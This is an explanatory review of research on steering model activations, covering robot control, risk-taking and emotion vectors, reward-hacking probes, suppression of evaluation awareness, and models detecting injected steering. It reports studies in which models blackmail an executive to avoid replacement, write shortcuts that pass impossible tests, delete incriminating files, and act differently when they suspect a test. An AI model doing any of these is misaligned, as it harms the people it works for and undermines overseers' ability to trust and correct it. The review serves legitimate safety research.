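A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of steering in centimetres of movement and number of tasks completed, without judging any text. Like other agents, these models work in a loop, since each movement changes the next camera image.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) presented the first such method in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They searched OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, for neurons whose fixed output vectors favour words such as "fast" or "slow", and held those neurons at a constant value. In simulation, the robot's arm moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons held constant than with the "slow" ones. The model evidently kept some link between these words and movement,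 although its training for robot control rewarded only correct actions.

Making a robot arm move further doesn't necessarily help it complete its task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tried the method at several strengths on four sets of simulated tasks. At the highest strength, steering for height cut the success rate from 71.4% to 27.4%, and steering for speed cut it to 1.8%. Steering often didn't produce the intended movement either. When they steered the arm upwards, it was slightly lower on average in all four sets, and when they steered for speed, it was slower in two.

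Their remedy is a controller, a standard tool in robotics, that measures how far the arm is from the target height or speed and adjusts the steering strength at every step. Success stayed between 71% and 76%, but average height and speed stayed within 4% of their unsteered values, so the controller seems to have preserved success largely by having little effect on the movement. A version that learned from a reward for completing each task as well as for moving faster did better on a second benchmark, where speed rose from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second and success from 40% to 48.9%.

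Newer robot models often start from random numbers and refine them into a smooth movement over several passes. Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) found in *DiMaS* that speed and vertical movement in two such models were "linearly decodable but not linearly steerable". A probe could read them, but adding a vector had inconsistent effects, and steering in opposite directions often changed the movement in the same way. Prompts such as "go faster" were no more reliable.

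Khayatan and colleagues replaced the fixed vector with a map from slow activations to fast ones. The map matches each slow activation to a point among the fast ones so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. The software then moves the activation part of the way to its match. Different activations therefore move in different directions, which is necessary if, for example, the fast ones lie along a curve. The method both increased and decreased speed in both models, with little loss of success. It changed vertical movement in only one of them and lowered success, partly because an arm that stays low can't lift an object into a basket.

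The largest gains come from steering towards success itself. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, recorded 15 attempts at each task and edited the activations with

h' = (1 − β)·h + β·C·h

where C is a matrix that largely keeps the directions in which activations vary during successes but not during failures, and shrinks the others. The strength β lies between 0 and 1. On ten long household tasks in simulation, the success rate of the model π0.5 rose from 43% to 80%. A mean-difference vector added only 4 points, and fine-tuning on the same 15 attempts lowered the rate slightly.

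For those tasks, Miao and colleagues used an early version of the model because the fully trained one rarely fails. Further training alone might therefore have produced some of the 37-point gain. But the method also raised the success rate of GR00T N1.5, a fully trained model, from 59% to 75% on seven kitchen tasks with changing layouts. On a physical robot, it raised the average success rate of another version of π0.5 by about 40 points across three tasks, such as opening a drawer, with 15 trials of each.

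## Which directions move an agent's choices, and which only its self-description?

A steering vector can change what a model writes about itself without changing what it does. Two 2026 studies seem to conflict on when this happens, even though both made their vectors from text about people that had nothing to do with the task. Kocielnik and colleagues used descriptions of people who love risk. Their vectors changed models' answers to questionnaires but not how much the models gambled. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used short stories about people feeling various emotions. Their vectors changed how often one of Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail.

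### Two gambles and two questionnaires

Kocielnik and colleagues used two gambles that psychologists have long used with people. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards and what each kind of card is worth. It then says how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it says how many times it would pump up a balloon that earns money with every pump but bursts at an unknown point, which wipes out the money. The score for both is

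log P(more than half the maximum) − log P(half or fewer)

The researchers read this directly from the model's answer probabilities, so the model writes no reasoning first.

One questionnaire, the BFI-44, has 44 statements about personality, none of which mentions risk. Kocielnik and colleagues combined the answers using the finding that human risk-takers tend to be more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious. The other questionnaire, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent would be to do each of 30 risky things.

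They made vectors in nine ways, from four kinds of source:

| Source | Methods | What the risk-seeking side contains |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Orders or intentions, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" |
| The model's own choices | 2 | Card or balloon problems where the model would go furthest |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 3 | For example, someone who "seeks thrills and adventure" |
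| Personality profiles | 2 | Traits such as outgoing and careless, with no mention of risk |

The own-choice vectors come from a set of problems given to the model without telling it to be bold or careful. The problems were ranked by the number of cards the model would turn over on average. One of the two methods takes the mean difference between the upper and lower halves of the ranking, and the other trains a probe to tell the halves apart.

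They applied each vector to four open models, at about every second layer in the middle of the network:

h' = h + α·σ·v

Here σ is how much activations ordinarily vary along v, and α was 1 in the main tests. The effect on each test is the difference in score between a run with the vector added and a run with it subtracted. Eight random directions per model showed how large this difference can be by chance. An effect counted only if it went the intended way and exceeded 3.5 standard deviations of the random results.

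### Descriptions change answers, and past choices change gambles

Each test in the table is one method applied to one model on one gamble or questionnaire. Effects are medians, measured in standard deviations of the random results.

| Source of the vector | Gambles: tests passed | Gambles: effect | Questionnaires: tests passed | Questionnaires: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
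| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | few | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 31 of 40, with profiles | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 31 of 40, with descriptions | 8.9 |

The trait vectors from descriptions and profiles together passed 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and none of the 40 gambling tests. Own-choice vectors passed most of the gambling tests and few, if any, of the questionnaire tests.

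The own-choice vectors don't represent a general taste for risk, though. They kept only 7% of their effect on the gamble they did not come from. For example, one method's card vector changed the card score by 0.85 but the balloon score by only 0.12. (A change of 0.85 is enough to raise the chance of turning over more than half the cards from about 40% to 60%.) The vectors can't simply represent "a large number" either, because both gambles ask for a number. Rahn and colleagues' exploration vector did carry over between two tasks, but those tasks were much more alike.

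Kocielnik and colleagues raised the steering strength, α, as high as 8 to check whether weak steering explained the trait vectors' failure on the gambles, but the average effect never exceeded 1.3 standard deviations. A few individual tests passed at higher strengths, mostly on the balloon task, but in others Qwen became more cautious with the cards.

They also put the original descriptions into the prompt, which qualifies the result. At α = 1, the thrill-seeking vector had about 1% of the prompt's effect on the gambles and 6% of its effect on the questionnaires. At α = 8, these figures reached only 7% and 21%. A description can therefore influence a gamble much more as a prompt than as a vector. But the trait prompts also affected self-description more than behaviour. The effect on gambling made up a median of 15% of their combined effect, compared with 51% for task instructions.

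### Removing the wording

Only the vectors made from task instructions had a sizeable effect on both gambles and questionnaires. They may change a disposition that underlies both. A simpler explanation is that an instruction to flip as many cards as possible includes the idea of a large quantity, so a vector made from it may push the model towards large numbers whether or not they are risky.

To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues made twelve further directions for such cues, including quantities, the wording of the task and the format of the answer. They projected all twelve out of each steering vector before using it. The task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on the gambles, with a 95% interval from 18% to 47%. The own-choice vectors kept 74%. Removing the quantity cues caused most of the loss for the task-instruction vectors, and their remaining effect did not pass the random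 control at any strength.

The 32% figure may understate how much of the effect is about risk. In the card task, taking more risk means turning over more cards, so a cue about quantity is also partly a cue about risk, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison between the gambles and the questionnaires is more informative. The task instructions' effect on self-description depended much less on the cues, since about 65% of it remained after the same removal.

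The vectors that change gambles also point in different directions from those that change questionnaire answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues projected the questionnaire-changing vectors out of the own-choice vectors, the own-choice vectors kept 92% of their effect on the gambles. Much more of the effect was lost when they projected related vectors out of the model's activations at every layer, instead of out of the steering vector. The two kinds of vector may therefore depend on some of the same later computation, even if they are at right angles where researchers add them.

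### Describing one level of risk and taking another

If one vector changes the gamble and another changes the self-description, a researcher can combine them. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed an own-choice vector B with a trait vector S:

v = (1 − β)·B + s·β·S

They then rescaled the result to length one. The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and s was either 1 or −1. For example, if B = (1, 0), S = (0, 1) and β = 0.5, then s = 1 gives the combined vector (0.71, 0.71), and adding it should raise both the risk the model takes and the risk it reports. With s = −1, the vector is (0.71, −0.71), and adding it should make the model take more risk but report less.

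This is largely what happened. With s = 1, risk-taking and self-description moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77.4% of cases (69% to 89% for individual models), compared with 8.5% for the matching vectors with s = 1. Making a model overstate its risk-taking was about as easy as making it understate it.

These percentages count only the direction of each change, so a slight shift counts as much as a large one. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the share of cases with opposite movements from 66% to 87% but weakened the effect on the gambles. Some models were also harder to steer when the two parts pushed in opposite directions. Ministral reached the intended state 29 percentage points less often than when they pushed in the same direction, while Qwen reached it equally often either way. The difficulty arose partly because some own-choice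 vectors also moved self-description slightly in the same direction as the gamble.

An auditor who only asks such a model about its attitude to risk could therefore get a misleading answer. Self-reports can also change even when the steering stays the same. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad asked three open models about emotion-like states while editing their activations. When the prompt included example reports from a different edit, the models' answers shifted towards those examples.

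Training may connect a model's choices to its self-description better than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than the four in the risk study. Zou and colleagues had already steered with emotion directions, but only in much smaller models. Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words. For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

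They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for emotion e is

v_e = (average for e) − (average over all emotions)

They also ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions in which its activations varied, and projected out enough of these directions to remove half of that variation.

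The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user mentions taking a painkiller, and only the dose changes. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the reading on the "afraid" vector goes up and the reading on the "calm" vector goes down. But the readings follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, not a lasting mood in Claude, so while Claude writes a story they can reflect a character's emotions.

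To test the vectors' effect on preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They had the model choose from every pair, in both orders, and turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then added a vector only at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that used to win half its comparisons would win about 77% with the "blissful" vector and 15% with "hostile".

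Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose readings best predicted the model's unsteered preferences also changed those preferences most when added (a correlation of 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices. But the model only chooses between descriptions of two activities and doesn't carry out either, so the result is closer to Kocielnik and colleagues' questionnaires than to their gambles.

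### Blackmail and impossible tests

The blackmail test measures an action, although in a fictional scenario. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The model was an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

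The two vectors had opposite effects, so the result can't be explained by steering simply disturbing the model. But unpleasant emotions don't consistently lead to misconduct. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps by removing some hesitation. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased it too, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with.

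The second test used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. When its correct solution was too slow, it noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The reading along the "desperate" direction rose with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed. Steering with "desperate" increased this kind of cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

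The model's wording did not reliably show how a vector was affecting its behaviour. Subtracting "calm" made the model cheat more and write outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, with no emotional wording, so an observer who judged the steering by the text could have missed its effect. In the risk study, by contrast, trait vectors changed the self-description but not the behaviour.

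### Do emotion vectors work on open models?

Other researchers have tried the experiment on open models. The closest replication, *Gemotions*, used 171,000 stories to make vectors for the same 171 emotions in Google's Gemma 4 31B. It ran the blackmail scenario 100 times under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Blackmail rate (%) |
|---|---|
| "Calm" added | 82 |
| No steering | 86 |
| "Desperate" added | 89 |
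| "Calm" subtracted | 91 |

The order matches Anthropic's result, but the differences are small. With 100 runs per condition, the 9-point gap between the top and bottom rows is about the size of the 95% margin of error, and the 3-point effect of "desperate" could easily be chance. Gemma blackmailed so often without steering that the rate could not rise much, but that doesn't explain why "calm" lowered it by only 4 points. None of the four conditions used a random vector.

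Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, included random vectors, and their results give reason for caution about studies that don't. They made vectors for six emotions from crowdsourced descriptions of real events, then tested small open models on strategic decisions such as whether to cooperate and how much to bid. They measured how far each decision moved as a share of the possible range, and how far it moved in the direction that research on people predicts.

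In the 23 models with reported results for both emotion and random vectors, emotion vectors moved decisions by an average of 25.6% of the range when the models reasoned step by step, and random vectors moved them by 26.3%. The average shift in the direction expected for people was 3.0% with emotion vectors and 0.3% with random ones. So the emotion had a small effect of its own, but most of the movement would have happened with any vector of that kind. In some models, such as the Gemma 3 family, decisions moved a good deal but hardly at all in the expected direction.

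Other studies offer less direct evidence. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering shifted emotion readings as intended in all nine models tested, but it measured activations, not decisions. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) steered a 4-billion-parameter agent on hacking exercises. The "calm" and "desperate" vectors both raised its score by about 2 points instead of having opposite effects. The gains from single vectors were too small to rule out chance, and the test measured success, not misconduct.

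### Why the two results differ

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Trait vectors for risk | Emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Four open models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an early snapshot for blackmail |
| Source | Mostly short descriptions of a kind of person | 1,200 stories per emotion, written by the model itself |
| Task | State one number, with no reasoning | Write emails or code, with reasoning |
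| Strength | 0.5 to 8 times the usual variation along the vector | Half the average length of an activation, in the preference test |

The model may be part of the explanation, because emotion vectors had much clearer effects in Claude than in the open models. But trait vectors can also affect small models' choices. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector made a model of similar size much more generous. They built it much as Kocielnik and colleagues built one of their three risk-taker vectors, which had no such effect on gambling. Giving money away directly expresses altruism, whereas the best number of cards to turn over depends on the odds as well as the player's attitude to risk.

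Strength is harder to compare because the two scales use different units. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, the usual variation along any one direction would be 1/√4096, or about 1.6% of an activation's length. On that assumption, the push in Claude's preference test was about 30 times as strong at each layer as the main setting in the risk study, and four times as strong as its highest setting. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true ratios could be quite different. Strength therefore remains a possible explanation, although an eightfold increase in the risk study did little to increase the trait vectors' effect on the gambles.

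The task may also matter. In the gambles, the vector can only affect the probabilities of a single answer, while in the blackmail and coding tests it acts on a long piece of reasoning in which each steered sentence becomes input for the next. Lin and colleagues found that steering shifted decisions more with step-by-step reasoning in 18 of the 23 models. Random vectors also had larger effects with reasoning in most models, so reasoning seems to amplify steering in general. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the gambles and letting the models reason before they answer.

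Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the emotion vectors may instead represent situations. The "desperate" vector, for example, may represent a situation in which an agent is running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperate characters would capture both the situation and the emotional language. On this view, adding the vector changes how the model represents its circumstances, much as subtracting the cheese vector made the maze agent act as if there were no cheese.

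This would fit the risk study well. The card problems used to make the own-choice vectors differed in the number of loss cards and the size of the gains and losses, so these vectors may partly represent how good the odds are. A description of a thrill-seeker doesn't mention the odds. If this is right, vectors change decisions when they alter something the decision depends on, and it matters less whether they come from stories or from the model's own choices. Neither study tested this directly.

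Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Positive emotion vectors made that model take more destructive actions, while negative ones made it stop and think. A vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait rather than an emotion, had much the same effect as one for "paranoia". Peiris suggests that both put the model in a context that calls for care. In another case, readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose when the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

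The idea of situational contexts is also flexible enough to fit almost any result after the fact. Peiris criticizes the emotional account as hard to falsify, but the situational account has the same problem until someone specifies in advance which situation each vector represents.

So the rule that a vector's source decides what it changes fits the nine methods in the risk study well, but it doesn't always hold. The methods in that study also differ in where the activations were taken. Kocielnik and colleagues took the own-choice activations at the point where the model was about to state its number, and most of the trait activations from neutral text. They argue that this difference can't fully explain the results, because the task-instruction vectors came from the same point as the own-choice vectors and lost most of their effect once the wording cues were gone. Extracting a vector at the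 point of decision is therefore not enough on its own, though it may help.

A more direct comparison would use vectors from different sources in one model, on one task, at matched strengths. The coding test would suit this because cheating is easy to count. Researchers could compare the emotion vectors with vectors made from the model's own cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes one way to make the latter. The method takes passages of reasoning in which a model commits to a hack, pairs them with short honest alternatives, and trains a vector to make the honest alternatives more probable.

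## Can directions help to test and monitor agents?

A developer could use a direction that tracks cheating to monitor an agent without steering it, and pause the run if the reading gets too high. Researchers also steer agents purely as an experiment, for example to find out whether an agent that behaves well in a safety test would still do so if it didn't recognize the test. Such experiments are harder to interpret if the model can detect that someone has changed its activations.

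### Detecting reward hacking

An agent that is rewarded for passing tests may copy the answers or exploit a bug in the grader. Developers can have a second language model read everything the agent writes, but this is slow and expensive, and it can miss cheating that the agent doesn't write about.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an alternative that reads the agent's activations. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, ran three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Goodfire seems to define reward hacking broadly. Its examples include copying a remembered solution word for word, which breaks the instruction to solve the problem independently, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning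 about hidden tests, which an honest agent might do too.

The direction is a mean difference computed from simple, artificial code examples. To find out what it represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages with the highest readings. One is about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes a network that cheated at its task by hiding information in an image. Because the direction also responds to cheating described in prose, it probably isn't just a quirk of the code examples.

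But writing those two passages doesn't involve cheating. In 2023, Zou and colleagues' lie detector similarly flagged honest text about lying. An agent that considers a shortcut and rejects it might also get a high reading. The signal shows that the model represents something related to cheating, but not that it represents its own conduct as cheating.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that a language model reading the agent's reasoning misses, and that they work well beyond their training data. The company has a commercial interest in both claims, so independent tests would be valuable. Taking a reading with a probe, like adding a vector, requires only a tiny fraction of the computation used to run the model.

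A probe's alarms are less reliable when reward hacking is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of runs that contain reward hacking and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If half of 10,000 runs contain reward hacking, the probe raises 4,500 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 1% do, it raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A probe could therefore do very well on benchmarks where most runs contain reward hacking and still raise more false alarms than correct ones in ordinary use. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause runs and to find broken or impossible tasks, so that developers can fix them before training continues. False alarms should be less of a problem when looking for bad tasks, since a developer can start with the tasks that set off the most alarms.

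*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also found signs of reward hacking in activations, often before they appeared in the final output. The study trained simple classifiers on the features of sparse autoencoders and scored every token. The signal lasted throughout the reasoning, but its timing differed from model to model, so a rule tuned to one model may not suit another. The study used only one reward-hacking benchmark.

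### When an agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can make a model seem safer or less safe in a test than it really is. A model may behave better if it expects someone to examine its conduct, but *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model can also comply more readily with harmful requests if it sees no real consequences.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compares agents' behavior in tests and in real use. It covers long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than on comparable decisions in real use. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference, and correct and incorrect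 descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning it would otherwise respect.

This complicates steering experiments, because a single direction for "this is a test" may carry little information about how the model represents the test's purpose.

### Suppressing the suspicion

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to use steering to measure the effect of evaluation awareness. Anthropic collected 14 vectors that might represent or support this awareness. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the assistant is an AI undergoing testing in one prompt and an AI talking with a user in the other. Anthropic subtracted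 the vectors one at a time, at every token.

The main test used 100 artificial scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The table also shows two other tests.

| Test | Runs in which the unsteered model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9%, depending on the vector |
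| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Scenarios about financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the main test, all the vectors made the model mention a test less often, but most produced misaligned actions in 5% of cases or fewer, and some produced none. As a control, Anthropic also steered with ten random features, which reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 responses. Chance could easily explain one misaligned action in 100 scenarios, but given the control result, it is unlikely to explain eight or nine.

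The random features are a weaker control for the four prompt-pair vectors, because they may not match those vectors in strength. Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the other features, but it scaled the four vectors separately and did not standardize their length.

One of the card's main examples uses a prompt-pair vector. The model plays an assistant that has shared a company's secrets with students and learns that a compliance scan might detect this. Without steering, it refuses to delete the files. With the testing vector subtracted, it carries out its routine tasks and then deletes them. The unsteered response had not mentioned a test, so the change suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested may have influenced the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering.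 Anthropic suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may have damaged its reasoning.

Anthropic saw similar effects in longer conversations with an automated auditor. Subtracting some vectors made the model comply with harmful instructions more often, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. The strongest effects were well outside the range seen with random features.

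Even a well-controlled result doesn't show exactly how the deployed model would behave. The steered model is still reading contrived emails, with part of its response to them removed, rather than facing a real situation. The vector may also remove something useful. A feature for fake or suspicious content could help a model recognise a fraudulent request, so removing it might make the model more gullible in real use as well. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the vectors also encode ethical behaviour, since the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, but it can't rule this out. Tests with random directions can't rule it out either, because they control for the strength of the steering but not for other meanings that a chosen vector carries.

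Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, and comparisons with other models give some idea of how much. In the artificial scenarios, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering, slightly more than Sonnet 4.5 did with the most effective vector. In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, far more than the steered Sonnet 4.5. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted much more strongly to the same steering, so training had evidently also improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on suspecting a test.

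### How large is the effect in newer models?

Anthropic has continued to look for evaluation awareness in its models' activations, and it both measured and suppressed this awareness when assessing Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

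*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the system card that interpretability readings connected evaluation awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. These percentages count scores of 6 or more. The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't directly comparable, because it also counts cases where the model considered that it might be in a test but didn't act on the thought.

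cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% can't answer this. If the model suspects a test and reports a mistake honestly, a judge may connect the two, although the model might have reported the mistake anyway. To estimate the effect, one has to change the suspicion and compare what the model does.

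Changing the prompt is a simple way to do that. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task on which the models often cheated, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The author calls the result tentative. It comes from one environment and the wording that seemed most revealing in earlier tests.

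This result does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference. A line about measuring agent behaviour also hints at the objective, which did matter in their study.

### Putting an activation into words

A reading along a direction only answers the question that the researcher chose to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that describes an activation in ordinary language instead. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

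‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of text, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. The finished descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

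The descriptions contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any token referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. On a blackmail scenario, however, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, perhaps because the sampled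 tokens missed the relevant passage.

The model's true belief isn't observable, so the researchers checked whether the measurement moved as expected. Adding a vector for evaluation awareness raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. This mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect the vector. In a better test, they made the prompts more realistic without editing the activations directly. The measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

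The method can also produce steering vectors. In one experiment, a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of one token in the prompt so that it spoke of a penalty instead of a reward. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the activation at that token:

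v = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector. The edit didn't name odd numbers as the answer, so the description had evidently captured something the choice depended on. In a rhyming task, the same kind of edit worked only about half the time.

### Can a model notice that someone is steering it?

If models can sometimes describe their own activations, they may also notice when someone edits them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic, in experiments first published in 2025. To make a vector for a concept such as "ocean", Lindsey recorded the activation for "Tell me about ocean" and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether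 it detected one and what it was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently said that it noticed something, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the word. Without the last condition, a model could pass by writing about oceans for a sentence or two and then inferring from its own text that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and Opus 4 did about as well. Opus 4.1 and the other production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

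In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model's reply was that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. The model usually did not report weak injections, while very strong ones led to nonsense or text dominated by the concept. Random vectors had to be much longer than concept vectors before the model reported any of them, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

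A vector might simply make the model more likely to say yes. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers from Opus 4.1. By contrast, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this bias fully explained the apparent detection in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Injection increased "yes" answers just as much when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

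Later studies of open models found evidence that avoids this objection. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models had to identify which of ten tokens contained the injected vector, so a tendency to answer yes couldn't help. All three did better than the 10% expected from guessing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection to two groups of features. One group normally produces the answer that there is no injection. The other responds to a wide range of changes in the activations and suppresses the first group, which allows the model to report an injection. Models that had completed only the first stage of training, on ordinary text, lacked this mechanism.

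Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, showed that models can learn to detect steering much more reliably. They fine-tuned seven open models on examples with and without injected vectors and tested them on 121 new concepts. They expected this to be learnable because a steering vector shifts an activation away from its usual range. If activations vary with covariance Σ, the ease of detecting a vector v at strength a is

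a·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

For a vector of length one, and activations that vary independently along it, this is the strength divided by the standard deviation in that direction. At a strength of 4, a detector that flags anything more than three standard deviations above the mean would catch 84% of injections along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but fewer than 1% along one with a standard deviation of 8. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose with strength, from 0% at 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

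The researchers also tested whether detection helps a model resist. They steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions.

| Model | Injections detected before and after training (%) | Steered wrong answers before and after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 / 95.5 | 21.2 / 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 / 90.8 | 14.1 / 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 / 85.5 | 24.2 / 28.6 |
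| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 / 50.0 | 33.0 / 45.6 |
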